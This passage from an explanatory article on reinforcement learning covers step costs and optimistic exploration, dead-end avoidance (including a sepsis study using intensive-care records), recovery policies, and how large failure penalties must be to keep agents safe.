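where k is the greatest distance from the goal, p the probability that the critic responds on a given step, and b the number of actions per state. The time now grows in proportion to the number of states for a given k, where unaided search could be exponential. A critic who responds on one step in ten raises the limit tenfold, but does not bring back the exponential growth.

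Learning time still depends on |S| because the critic's feedback arrives after the learner has moved on, and the learner may not return to the state it applies to for a long time. Whitehead therefore considered a learner that can undo any move the critic penalises. If one move in four leads towards the goal, the learner makes three wrong moves on average before each right one. Undoing each wrong move takes another move, so each step of the solution takes seven moves on average, however large the rest of the space is. Starting a new attempt after each penalty also makes the time proportional to the length of the solution.

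A penalty from this critic is less informative than praise when there are many actions. If only one of four actions is correct, praise identifies it, while a penalty rules out just one of the other three. The critic must also know the best action in every state, so the result applies to teaching a skill that someone has already mastered.

### Does this carry over to neural networks?

A table stores a separate estimate for each action in each state, so an action keeps its initial estimate until the agent tries it. In a neural network, changing one estimate also changes others, so optimism about untried actions can fade before the agent tries them. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) argued in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that this optimism largely persists. A network's first estimates are usually near 0, and subtracting a constant from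 every reward lowers the true values below these estimates, so the network starts out optimistic.

In a maze, subtracting a constant from the rewards sped up Q-learning more than a conventional bonus for rarely visited states. Subtracting 0.5 also improved exploration by deep Q-networks, which estimate action values with a neural network, on Mountain Car and four grid-navigation tasks. A popular curiosity bonus, a positive reward for unfamiliar states, made these networks explore less well than no bonus at all. The bonus starts high everywhere, which raises the true values above the network's initial estimates and makes untried actions look poor. When a constant was subtracted so that the bonus was never positive, it improved exploration.

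More recent evidence comes from a less familiar kind of task. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained a deep Q-network to control a genetic algorithm, a search program that improves a string of bits by making and mixing random variants. The agent chose how many variants to try in each round. Its reward was the improvement achieved minus the number of candidates tested. The researchers then added different constants to this reward and measured the number of tests needed to find the best string, divided by the string's length:

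| Constant added | 50 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5.66 | 6.81 | 7.89 | 8.60 |
| 0 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| −1 | 4.99 | 5.68 | 6.58 | 7.04 |
| −3 | 5.05 | 5.42 | 5.98 | 6.48 |
| −5 | 5.00 | 5.52 | 5.67 | 6.12 |
| Near-optimal policy | 4.93 | 5.31 | 5.61 | 5.75 |

Every negative shift in the rewards helped, even though the rewards were already mostly negative. Without a shift, the agent tended to get stuck choosing the smallest number of variants, and making up to half of its moves random did not fix this. The best shift was larger for larger problems. Sun and colleagues had no theory for choosing the shift, and Nguyen and colleagues fitted a formula to the rewards seen during 10,000 random warm-up steps.

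Part of the shift's benefit may come from compensating for a discount factor that was too low. Raising γ from 0.99 to 1 without the shift improved the score on 100 bits from 6.44 to 5.50, close to the 5.44 that the fitted shift achieved at γ = 0.99. Using the fitted shift with γ = 1 gave a slightly worse 5.63. The shift at γ = 0.99 still led to good policies sooner.

Both studies concern agents that choose actions by comparing value estimates. Policy-gradient methods don't choose actions that way, and many subtract an average from the returns, which removes much of the effect of a constant shift. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, failed to find good policies in the genetic-algorithm task, even after the researchers tuned its settings and rewarded it for varying its actions.

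### When step costs do not help

An agent gains little from systematic search if random movement finds the goal quickly. Georgiev and colleagues found that, in a large grid with no obstacles, a Q-learner with step costs that always took its best-rated move needed longer to find the goal than one that moved at random. In a smaller grid with more obstacles, the random learner took longer. Koenig and Simmons's bounds concern the worst possible layout and luck, and ordinary tasks can be much easier. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) notes that deep reinforcement learning often succeeds with random exploration, although its theoretical worst case is exponential.

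If an agent never finds the goal and its only feedback is a step cost of 1, every action value settles at −1/(1 − γ), and the agent has no basis for choosing between actions. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as part of the reason a step cost failed to reduce the number of steps its agent needed to bring simulated crystals to a stable structure. To avoid the problem, it suggests that early in training the agent should get plenty of experience near the end of the task.

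A fixed penalty per time step can work well even on physical robots. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave four kinds of robot −1 per time step until they reached a goal. The robots learned from scratch to act from camera images within two to three hours. How often the untrained policy reached the goal by chance was a good early sign of whether learning would succeed.

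Adding more detailed feedback to a step penalty can make learning faster. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It trained more slowly with a reward of −1 per step and +100 at the target than with a reward that also reflected the direction and size of each turn, but both rewards led to equally good final performance.

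Optimism is harmful when the agent can't test it. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded moves, so an overestimate for an unrecorded action stays uncorrected. Sun and colleagues found that offline learners did worse when rewards were shifted down and better when they were shifted up. Even when the agent can practice live, a step cost can lead it to quit early if quitting is possible, and its tendency to try new moves is dangerous if some of them lead into traps.

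The right step penalty can be hard to choose when the other rewards are unreliable. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024), a language model ranked states in a small grid task, and the researchers trained a reward model to score states based on these error-prone rankings. When the agent's reward was the score itself, it needed a step penalty to stop it from exploiting the score, but many of the penalty sizes they tried prevented it from settling on a policy. Rewarding the change in score from one state to the next made the result much less sensitive to the size of the penalty.

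## How can penalties keep an agent out of dead ends?

Step costs encourage an agent to try every move it has not yet tried, which is dangerous if it cannot undo some of them. A car heading for a wall, for example, reaches a point where it will crash however the driver brakes or steers. Such a state is a dead end, where a bad outcome follows whatever the agent does. To stay safe, the agent has to avoid the dead end, but the penalty usually comes only with the crash.

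*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that can keep acting after it enters a dead end but will reach a bad ending whatever it does. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which the agent has zero chance of reaching the goal, whatever it does. This definition also covers a robot that lies at the foot of a staircase forever and never reaches any ending.

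### Why a penalty for failure alone teaches slowly

Suppose a robot steps off a ledge, passes through five squares on the way down, and gets −1 only when it hits the bottom. Each square offers four moves, but all of them lead further down. Every estimate starts at 0, α and γ are both 1, and the robot always takes its best-rated move.

The first fall lowers only the estimate for the move the robot made in the last square. The best estimate in that square is still 0, because the robot has not tried the other three moves. After four falls it has tried them all, and on the fifth fall an estimate in the square above drops. Each square takes four falls, so the estimate for stepping off the ledge first changes on the 21st fall. With γ = 0.9, the penalty would also have shrunk from −1 to −0.59 by then. In the six-square example, where the pit lay directly below square B, a single fall made "down"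 the worst-rated move.

A learner can spread a penalty to earlier states faster. *TW-CRL* (2025) treats every failed attempt as a gradual movement towards a trap and gives negative feedback to the states along the way. This can also penalise good moves, because the early part of a failed attempt may have been harmless.

Dead ends slow learning even more when the reward is far away. Fatemi and colleagues call this combination the bridge effect. If half the moves on each square of a 25-square bridge lead forward and half off the edge, an agent moving at random gets across about once in 34 million attempts.

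An agent can also see too few dead ends to recognise them. In Spanner, a standard planning problem, a worker walks one way along a corridor, collecting single-use spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. Walking past a spanner that will be needed leads to a dead end. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) found that learned policies failed when a problem had more spanners or nuts than the training examples. The paper also tested a version that calculated every state's value exactly instead of estimating it from samples, and the resulting policy solved every test problem. The other policies therefore probably failed because training had sampled dead ends too rarely.

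### Discounting can make a trap acceptable

A penalty on every step can keep an agent out of endless traps, since an agent stuck in one is penalized forever, but whether it does depends on the discount factor. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, showed that with step penalties and no discounting, if some plan is certain to reach the goal, then the best plan is too, but that this guarantee fails with discounting.

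Take a step cost of 1 and γ = 0.9. A shortcut reaches the goal in one step 90% of the time, but 10% of the time it drops the agent into an endless trap. Reaching the goal in one step costs 1, while paying 1 per step for ever costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the expected cost of the shortcut is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

A safe route takes three steps, with a total discounted penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The agent therefore takes the shortcut, despite a one-in-ten chance of never arriving. Without discounting, the total penalty is infinite in the trap and 3 on the safe route, so the agent takes the safe route.

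Raising the discount factor reduces the risk the agent will accept, but does not eliminate it:

| Discount factor | Shortcut | Safe route | Highest trap risk the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 10.9 | 2.97 | 2% |
| 1 | infinite | 3 | none |

The agent still chooses the shortcut if a reward of 1 at the goal replaces the step cost. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first step counts in full and a reward on the third step is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81. The shortcut is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the safe route is worth 0.81.

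The journal version of the work, *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002), shows that this behaviour arises because discounting makes an agent optimistic in the face of uncertainty. The agent values a journey of T steps at γᵀ⁻¹, which falls steeply at first and then levels off as T grows. With γ = 0.9, a 50-step journey is worth 0.006 and an endless one is worth 0, so the agent sees little difference between arriving late and never arriving. It also prefers an even chance of one step or five, worth 0.828, to a certain three steps, worth 0.81. Koenig and Liu's remedy, the Selective State-Deletion Method, works with standard planning programs.

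Dropping the discount factor helps only if some plan avoids every dead end. If every plan has some chance of reaching one, all of them have an infinite expected cost, so a plan with a 1% risk scores no better than one with a 90% risk. Kolobov and colleagues offer two ways to rank such plans. If the loss from failure is limited, as when someone misses a concert they bought a ticket for, the designer can give the agent a fixed penalty for failing. If no fixed penalty could match the loss, as for climbers on Mount Everest, the agent should first maximise its chance of reaching the goal and then choose the lowest-cost plan that achieves this chance.

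A fixed penalty for dead ends can make a state from which the agent could still reach the goal look worse than a dead end. Suppose a dead end has a penalty of 100, and a nearby state offers only one action, which has a penalty of 10.1 and reaches the goal one time in ten, otherwise leading to a dead end. The expected penalty from that state is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1. Kolobov and colleagues correct this by letting the agent give up in any state and take the penalty of 100. If the dead-end penalty is high enough, the resulting plan also maximises the chance of reaching the goal.

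### A separate value for bad endings

Fatemi and colleagues kept the task's own reward and had the agent learn a second set of action values, Q_D, that tracks only bad endings. Q_D is learned from a separate reward, which is −1 for reaching a bad ending and 0 for every other move, with no discounting. Each attempt therefore has a return of −1 if it ends badly and 0 if it ends well. The average return is minus the probability of a bad ending, so an optimal Q_D(s,a) of −0.8 means that after taking action a in state s, even the best later choices leave an 80% chance of a bad ending. In a dead end, every action has a value of −1, no matter how many steps remain before the bad ending.

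The agent then uses these values to limit its exploration. The researchers call a policy secure if it chooses an action with probability at most 1 − λ whenever that action leads to a dead end with probability λ or more. The agent can't check this condition directly, because it knows neither which states are dead ends nor how likely each move is to reach one. But it can satisfy the condition by following a simple rule, in which π(s,a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s:

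π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a)

An action with Q_D = −0.8 therefore gets a probability of at most 0.2. Suppose this action leads to a dead end 70% of the time, fails immediately 5% of the time, and otherwise leads to a state where even the best play fails 20% of the time. The total risk is 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80. The rule always satisfies the security condition because the total risk includes the chance of entering a dead end and so can't be smaller.

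Two of the researchers, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), describe the algorithm in detail in a patent application, *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*. All Q_D estimates start at 0, which they call a "presumption of innocence", so at first the agent chooses every action equally often. After each move, it updates Q_D by ordinary Q-learning. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to 1 + Q_D(s,a). If one of four actions has a value of −0.8 and the others 0, the weights are 0.2, 1, 1 and 1, and the agent takes the risky action about 6% of the time. If all the actions have a value of −1, it chooses among them at random.

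On the six-square floor, with α = 0.5, the first three falls from square B would lower the cap on "down" to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125.

The agent still has to fall in order to learn, and the penalty still travels back one square at a time. Once the penalty reaches the edge, a capped agent would almost stop stepping off. An agent that makes a random move a tenth of the time keeps falling even when it knows where the edge is. On the simplified bridge above, it would fall in about 72% of its attempts to cross. Avoiding dead ends doesn't prevent the agent from learning the task. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri prove that Q-learning still finds the optimal values if the agent keeps visiting every state that is not a dead end.

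In the inventors' bridge game, every step off the bridge started a fall of random length. With capped exploration, the agent learned to cross a 25-square bridge in fewer than 3,000 attempts. The inventors estimate that ordinary Q-learning might need tens of millions of attempts at that length. They tested Q-learning only on bridges of up to 15 squares, where it could already take millions.

The rule can't always hold. If all four actions in a state carry a 90% risk, each has a cap of 0.1, and the caps add up to only 0.4. The agent must still choose an action, so it ends up choosing each one a quarter of the time. If each action always has the same outcome in a given state, this never happens outside a dead end, because at least one action has no risk.

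### Dead ends in intensive care

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, applied this method to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A medical dead end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. Experimenting with treatments on such patients would be unethical, so the researchers used the records of 19,611 people in intensive care, of whom 1,881 died.

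The researchers summarised 44 measurements for each patient in four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours. They sorted the treatments into 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state. Another learned Q_D, using a reward of −1 for death, and a third learned a matching value, Q_R, using a reward of +1 for recovery. Because deaths were rare, they added two final steps from patients who died to every training batch of 64.

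In theory, every treatment in a dead end has a Q_D of −1. Because the estimates were imperfect, the researchers used a looser test and raised a red flag when the median Q_D across the 25 treatments fell below −0.25 and the median Q_R fell below 0.75. A red flag therefore indicates high risk but does not prove that a patient is beyond rescue.

The researchers tested the method on 2,942 patients whose records they had not used in training, 282 of whom died. Among those who died, 32.6% had a red flag for more than eight hours in a row, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Twenty-four hours before death, the method classified more than 12% of the treatments given to these patients as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, it classified 2.7% of them as being in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Because survivors far outnumbered deaths, even that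 low rate would produce about five false warnings across the whole test group, compared with about eight correct ones.

The researchers also compared 74 patients who died with 77 survivors around the time of each patient's first flag. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before that flag, and the treatments doctors gave had lower values than the five best-rated ones. They took this as a sign that better treatments had been available.

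Hospital records alone can't establish that a treatment caused a death. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the patients they are most worried about, so a treatment can look deadly because of who receives it. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that treatment decisions can also reflect a patient's lifestyle or insurance status. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the patients who died were not inherently different from those who survived, because the two groups looked alike before they were flagged as high-risk. But the researchers aligned the records at the moment each patient crossed a risk threshold, which makes some similarity likely, and the groups may have differed in ways the records don't show.

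The records also can't show what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive, and the definition of a dead end depends on that. Where doctors rarely tried a treatment, the network has to extrapolate. The researchers counted the last record of a patient who died as the death, even if the patient had asked to stop treatment, so some apparent dead ends may reflect that choice. They did not test the method on another hospital's patients or ask clinicians to review the treatments it advised against. They intended the flags as warnings for doctors and said nobody should deny treatment based on the flags alone.

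Killian and colleagues argued that averages can hide rare disasters. Their version estimates the whole distribution of outcomes and scores each treatment by the average of its worst cases. For example, a treatment with a 5% risk of death has an average of −0.05, but the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is −0.5. This version gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%. Part of the gain comes from the scoring method itself, because the worst-case average is never higher than the ordinary one and so falls below any fixed threshold at least as early. The hospital then chooses how many false alarms to accept.

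### Recovery policies

A cap makes dangerous actions rare, but an agent can also replace them with safer ones. In Recovery RL, the agent has a task policy and a recovery policy that only tries to avoid failure. A network called the safety critic estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

The original critic estimated the risk of continuing with the task policy, which is high early in training because that policy still performs poorly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, decides that narrow roads are dangerous, and stops practising on them. With an expert ready to take over, the beginner can keep practising as long as the expert could still save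 the car. The paper's critic therefore estimates the risk of failure if the recovery policy takes over after the proposed action. With a perfect recovery policy and no discounting, this risk is −Q_D.

Zhang and colleagues discount future failures, so the threshold has to account for how long an agent can take to fail after entering a dead end. If actions have deterministic outcomes and every dead end leads to failure within H steps, an action that enters one has a discounted risk of at least γᴴ, while a safe action has a risk of 0. A threshold of γᴴ therefore keeps the agent out of every dead end, provided the risk estimates are exact. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the threshold is about 0.35.

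The researchers trained the critic and the recovery policy on two million recorded moves, then let simulated robots learn to reach targets while avoiding hazards. The table gives the number of safety violations during this second stage, with the final reward in brackets:

| Robot | No safety measures | Critic judges task policy | Critic judges recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple point robot | 12,375 (12.6) | 408 (1.2) | 236 (14.1) |
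| Car | 14,850 (16.7) | 1,006 (1.8) | 786 (15.4) |
| Four-legged robot | 31,450 (17.0) | 546 (7.0) | 706 (7.0) |

For the point robot and the car, the new critic greatly increased the reward and reduced violations. For the four-legged robot, it earned a similar reward to the old critic but led to more violations during training. The counts leave out violations in the recorded moves, half of which came from training without safety measures and half from random actions. On a physical robot, collecting that data would have caused damage too.

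The recovery policy also worked with task policies that had trained without it. The point robot's unconstrained policy caused a violation in about 75% of test attempts. With the recovery policy ready to take over, it caused none in 500 attempts, though its reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. The recovery policy took over much more often for the four-legged robot, in 78% of its steps.

A discounted critic can underestimate distant dangers. With γ = 0.9, a certain failure about 20 steps away counts as a risk of only about one in eight. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) trained a network without discounting. Its training target was 1 at the goal, 0 at a failure, and the estimated value of the next state everywhere else. If every attempt eventually reaches the goal or fails, the result is the probability that a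 given policy will reach the goal safely.

The network needed training examples that reached the goal. When Fontanari and colleagues trained it on failures alone, it labelled every state unsafe, including the 23.6% of test states that were safe. The data contained no successful endings to offset the effect of the failures on its estimates. A learner that uses Q_D needs successful endings for the same reason, even though they earn a reward of 0.

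Fontanari and colleagues then used the network to protect a simulated one-legged robot. A fast policy controlled the robot until the network estimated that a more careful backup policy had less than a 99% chance of success, and then the backup took over. At the level of random disturbance used in training, this raised the success rate from 90.8% to 97.2%. The researchers think the rate fell short of 99% because the fast policy led the robot into states that were rare in the training data. The network also estimates only this backup policy's chance of success, so it may reject a state from which a better policy could recover.

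With a complete model of the task, a program can check whether any safy policy exists, rather than rely on a single backup policy. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) does this for tasks where an action can have several outcomes. A policy counts as safe only if no possible outcome leads to failure. By this standard, a state with an unavoidable one-in-a-million risk of failure is unsafe, even though it is not a dead end.

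Small risks matter most when a robot trains without anyone to reset it after a mistake. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) points out that the robot's chance of never getting permanently stuck is the product of its chances of avoiding this at each step. If the risk is one in a thousand per step, the robot has a 37% chance of not being stuck after 1,000 steps, and about a one in 22,000 chance after 10,000 steps.

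Some programs look for irreversible changes by checking whether two successive states could have occurred in the opposite order. This fails when an object has fallen out of the robot's reach and lies still on the floor, because successive states are then identical. *REVERSAL-BENCH* therefore uses a simulation to test whether the robot can return to an earlier state.

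## How large must a penalty be to prevent harm?

An agent that maximises its return will accept a penalty if it gains more than the penalty takes away. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per move, and driving through a flower bed saves it four moves. If the penalty for driving through the bed is 3 points, the robot does it on every trip, because it still comes out 1 point ahead. If the penalty is 5 points, it goes round. A designer who can't list every shortcut might set a penalty of a million, but very large penalties can make learning slower and less reliable, so it helps to know how small a penalty can be and still prevent the harm.

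### A finite penalty can be enough

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) answered this question for deterministic tasks. The designer lists the failure states and subtracts a penalty p from the reward when the agent enters one. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Every state outside the kernel is either a failure state or a dead end, from which the agent cannot avoid failure.

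The theorem's main assumption is that an agent in a dead end can delay failure for at most T steps. This holds for any task with a finite number of states. If an agent survived for more steps than there are states, it would visit some state twice and could repeat that loop forever, so it would not have been in a dead end.

Under this assumption, there is a finite threshold p*. For every penalty above p*, an optimal policy that starts in the viability kernel never leaves it, and no other safe policy has a higher return. The researchers call the resulting values a safe value function.

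The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. From any state inside it, the agent can follow a policy that never fails. Such a policy never incurs the penalty, so the best safe return from each of these states doesn't depend on p. Let V_min be the lowest of these returns.

In a dead end, the agent can collect rewards for a limited time and then fails. If R is the largest reward available per step there, its return is at most

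R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − pγᵀ

The first term is the value of collecting R at every step, and the second is the penalty after the longest possible delay. As p grows, this limit decreases without bound while V_min stays the same. Once p is large enough, every move out of the kernel is worse than every move that stays inside. The optimal policy then never fails, so raising p further lowers only the values of states that this policy never visits.

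Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [ R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

Here R_out is the largest reward for a move that ends outside the kernel, and R_in is the smallest reward for a move that ends inside it. The bracketed term is an upper limit on what the agent could gain by leaving the kernel. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for the delay before the penalty arrives. A smaller penalty may be enough in a particular task, because the formula assumes the worst case for every term at once.

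### Delay, discounting and task rewards

Take a robot on a platform with no goal, where every move costs 1. Stepping off the edge costs nothing until the robot hits the ground k moves later and receives the penalty p. Staying on the platform for ever has a return of −1/(1 − γ), and stepping off has a return of −γᵏp. The robot therefore stays if

p > 1/((1 − γ)γᵏ)

The general formula gives the same threshold, with T = k − 1. Some values are:

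| Discount factor | Penalty after 1 move | After 5 moves | After 20 moves | After 50 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 64 | 2.1 million | 2 quadrillion |
| 0.9 | 11 | 17 | 82 | 1,940 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 105 | 122 | 165 |

With a low discount factor, a distant penalty has little effect on the robot's choice, so the threshold grows exponentially with the delay. Raising the discount factor fixes this, but it also gives more weight to the negative reward for each future step, which makes staying on the platform look worse. For a penalty that arrives after one move, the threshold therefore rises from 4 to 101.

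Massiani and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the earlier of two doomed states when one leads to the other. If the designer penalises the step off the platform, a penalty just above 10 is enough at γ = 0.9, however long the fall lasts. This only works if the designer knows which state is the first doomed one, and that is often hard to determine.

In one example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 per second while it falls. With the example's settings, the threshold for the penalty is about 4.4 if a fall lasts one second and about 39 if it lasts three.

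They also simulated a satellite that had to reach a certain orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range, using a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was 1 at the target, any penalty for failure above 0 was enough, because a satellite that was bound to fail could not collect any reward. They then rewarded the satellite for being near the right height, whatever its speed. A satellite on its way to a crash could now collect rewards as it passed that height, so the necessary penalty rose to 111. In a third version, they instead penalised high speeds and use of the thruster. This made some safe states worse than failure unless the penalty for failure was also large, and it had to be 136.

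Adding rewards in dead ends or penalties in safe states can raise the threshold, but adding rewards in safe states or penalties in dead ends never does. A penalty on every step applies in safe states, so a designer who adds one to speed up learning may also have to raise the penalty for failure.

### When a choice only changes the odds

If actions have uncertain outcomes, every policy may carry some risk of failure. A penalty can then at best lead the agent to the policy with the lowest risk. How large the penalty must be depends on how much the agent's choices affect that risk.

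Suppose an agent can choose between a one-move shortcut that fails 10% of the time and a safe route of three moves. Each move carries a penalty of 1, a failure carries a penalty of p instead, and there is no discounting. The expected penalty is 0.9 + 0.1p for the shortcut and 3 for the safe route, so the agent prefers the safe route only if p is above 21. If the shortcut fails 1% of the time, p has to be above 201. The smaller the difference in risk, the larger the penalty for failure must be before the agent takes the longer route.

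Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, looked for a penalty that works whatever the task's rewards are. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that always makes optimal policies safe, where a safe policy is one with the lowest possible probability of an unsafe ending. In the first version of the work, from 2023, they gave a formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state:

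min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) D/C }

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. D is the diameter, the longest average time the agent can take to reach an ending, counting only policies that are certain to reach one. C is the controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices determine whether the ending is safe. In the proof, it acts as the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of an unsafe ending. C is 1 if the outcome of every action is certain and the agent can reach a safe ending.

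The formula compares the most an agent can gain from a risk with the least it can expect to lose. Ordinary rewards can differ between two policies by at most about (R_max − R_min)D. A riskier policy raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least C, so a penalty of (R_max − R_min)D/C lowers its return by at least that amount on average.

The smallest useful example is a chain of four states:

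Every move costs 1, and the robot receives 0 once it has reached the goal, so R_min is −1 and R_max is 0. The longest route to an ending takes two moves, so D = 2. Nothing slips, so C = 1. The formula gives

(−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2

Walking to the goal has a return of −2, so the robot jumps into the hole if the reward for entering it is −1.5, but walks to the goal if that reward is −2.5.

For the shortcut that fails 10% of the time, D is 3 and C is 0.1, so the formula gives −30, although the true limit is −21. If reaching the goal in the four-state chain brought a reward of 5, the formula would give −12, even though the robot would walk to the goal without any penalty for the hole. The researchers first presented the formula as the exact threshold. By 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues were using D and C only to bound the Minmax penalty from above and below. They also proved that estimating it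 accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large task.

### Penalties from the agent's own estimates

A designer seldom knows the diameter or controllability of a task, so the researchers had the agent estimate a penalty while it learned. In the 2023 version, the agent records the lowest and highest rewards and state values it has encountered, all starting at 0. When it enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest, or with the lowest reward if that is lower. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty as the difference between the lowest and highest estimated state values. The rule works with any standard learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

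An agent that received R_min at each of D steps would have a return of R_min × D, and one that received R_max would have a return of R_max × D. The difference between these returns is the formula's result for C = 1. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the agent sometimes enters unsafe states by accident. Each accident can lower its value estimates, which makes the penalty larger.

The researchers tested the rule on a small grid with a wall and a patch of lava. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a random move replaced its choice a quarter of the time. For comparison, they also ran Q-learning with fixed penalties between 0 and 5. With small fixed penalties the agent learned unsafe policies, and with large ones it took longer to settle on a policy. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The researchers then varied the chance of a random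 move from 0 to 50%. Without random moves, a relatively small penalty was enough for the agent to avoid the lava consistently. With more randomness, it learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it still failed more often because it started beside the lava.

The learned penalty can also be too small. In the four-state chain, a Q-learning agent whose estimates start at 0 would see a lowest reward of −1 and a highest value of 0, so the penalty would be 1. Jumping into the hole would then give a total reward of −1 and walking to the goal −2, so the agent would keep jumping. The estimated value of the start would stay at −1, and the penalty would not increase. A reward of 1 at the goal, as in the lava grid, would solve this by raising the highest value.

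A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot had to drive to a goal among hazards, and the first collision ended the attempt with a reward of −1. The researchers compared TRPO, a policy-gradient method, with and without the learned penalty, and with two methods that treat collisions as a separate constraint. They ran each method ten times, with up to 1,000 steps per attempt. The three methods without the learned penalty collected high rewards but took risky routes, and frequent collisions kept their attempts short. With the learned penalty, TRPO collided far less often. It also collected less reward, partly because the task rewarded the robot for moving towards the goal and safer routes sometimes led away from it.

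The mathematics applies only to unsafe states that end the attempt. In the original version of the same task, where a robot can touch a hazard and drive on, the learned penalty still reduced violations, but the robot struggled to collect rewards. The rule also treats every unsafe state as equally bad. The researchers suggest multiplying the penalty by a weight for each kind of harm, so that breaking a vase is penalized less than hitting a baby. With a low enough weight, though, the agent would again accept some of these harms in exchange for reward.

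### Agents that keep some randomness

Many algorithms for training robots keep the policy random by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. A setting called the temperature determines the size of the bonus. With this bonus, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(value/temperature). This probability is never 0, so no finite penalty can rule out a dangerous action completely.

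Suppose a robot at a cliff edge has one safe action with a value of 0 and one fatal action with a value of −p. At a temperature of 1, a penalty of 5 leaves a 0.67% chance of the fatal action per visit, so a robot that visits the edge 1,000 times will almost certainly fall. A penalty of 10 reduces the chance to 0.0045% per visit, or about 4% over 1,000 visits. Raising the temperature to 5 with the same penalty increases the chance to 12% per visit.

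Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, proved a weaker version of the earlier theorem for this setting. For any small probability δ, there is a finite penalty above which the best policy gives each action that leads out of the viability kernel a probability of at most δ. By raising the penalty, the designer can also bring this policy as close as they like to the best random policy that never takes such actions. However, any fixed penalty becomes too small if the temperature rises far enough. If the robot stops choosing at random after training and always takes its most probable action, a large enough finite penalty ensures that it never fails in a task without outside disturbances.

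The entropy bonus can make this final policy more robust. Near a cliff, some actions are fatal, so a safe policy has fewer choices there and earns a smaller bonus. In the researchers' grid world, agents trained at higher temperatures took routes further from the edge. They also trained a simulated pendulum with a penalty of 90 for tipping more than 90 degrees from upright. The reward encouraged it to lean at 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. All the trained policies leaned towards that angle without falling, but those trained at higher temperatures stood closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances in tests.

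A simulated one-legged robot, trained with a penalty of 500 for falling, also coped better with disturbances after training at a higher temperature. But it hopped more slowly, and in some cases learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying up.

### Why very large penalties still cause trouble

According to *Safe Value Functions*, a penalty of a million leads to the same optimal policy as one just above the threshold. In the lava grid, however, larger penalties lengthened training. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the optimal policy and not how long an agent takes to find it.

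A large penalty can delay a Q-learning agent's return to a good move after a single accident. Suppose the agent uses a step size of 0.1 and slips into lava once while making a good move. A penalty of 2 lowers its estimate for that move by about 0.2, while a penalty of 1,000 lowers it by about 100. In the second case, the agent must make the move 44 more times without an accident to bring the error below 1. But it now prefers other moves, so it repeats this one only when it chooses at random. If it has four moves and chooses at random a tenth of the time, it will repeat the good one on only one visit in 40, and the correction will take about 1,760 visits.

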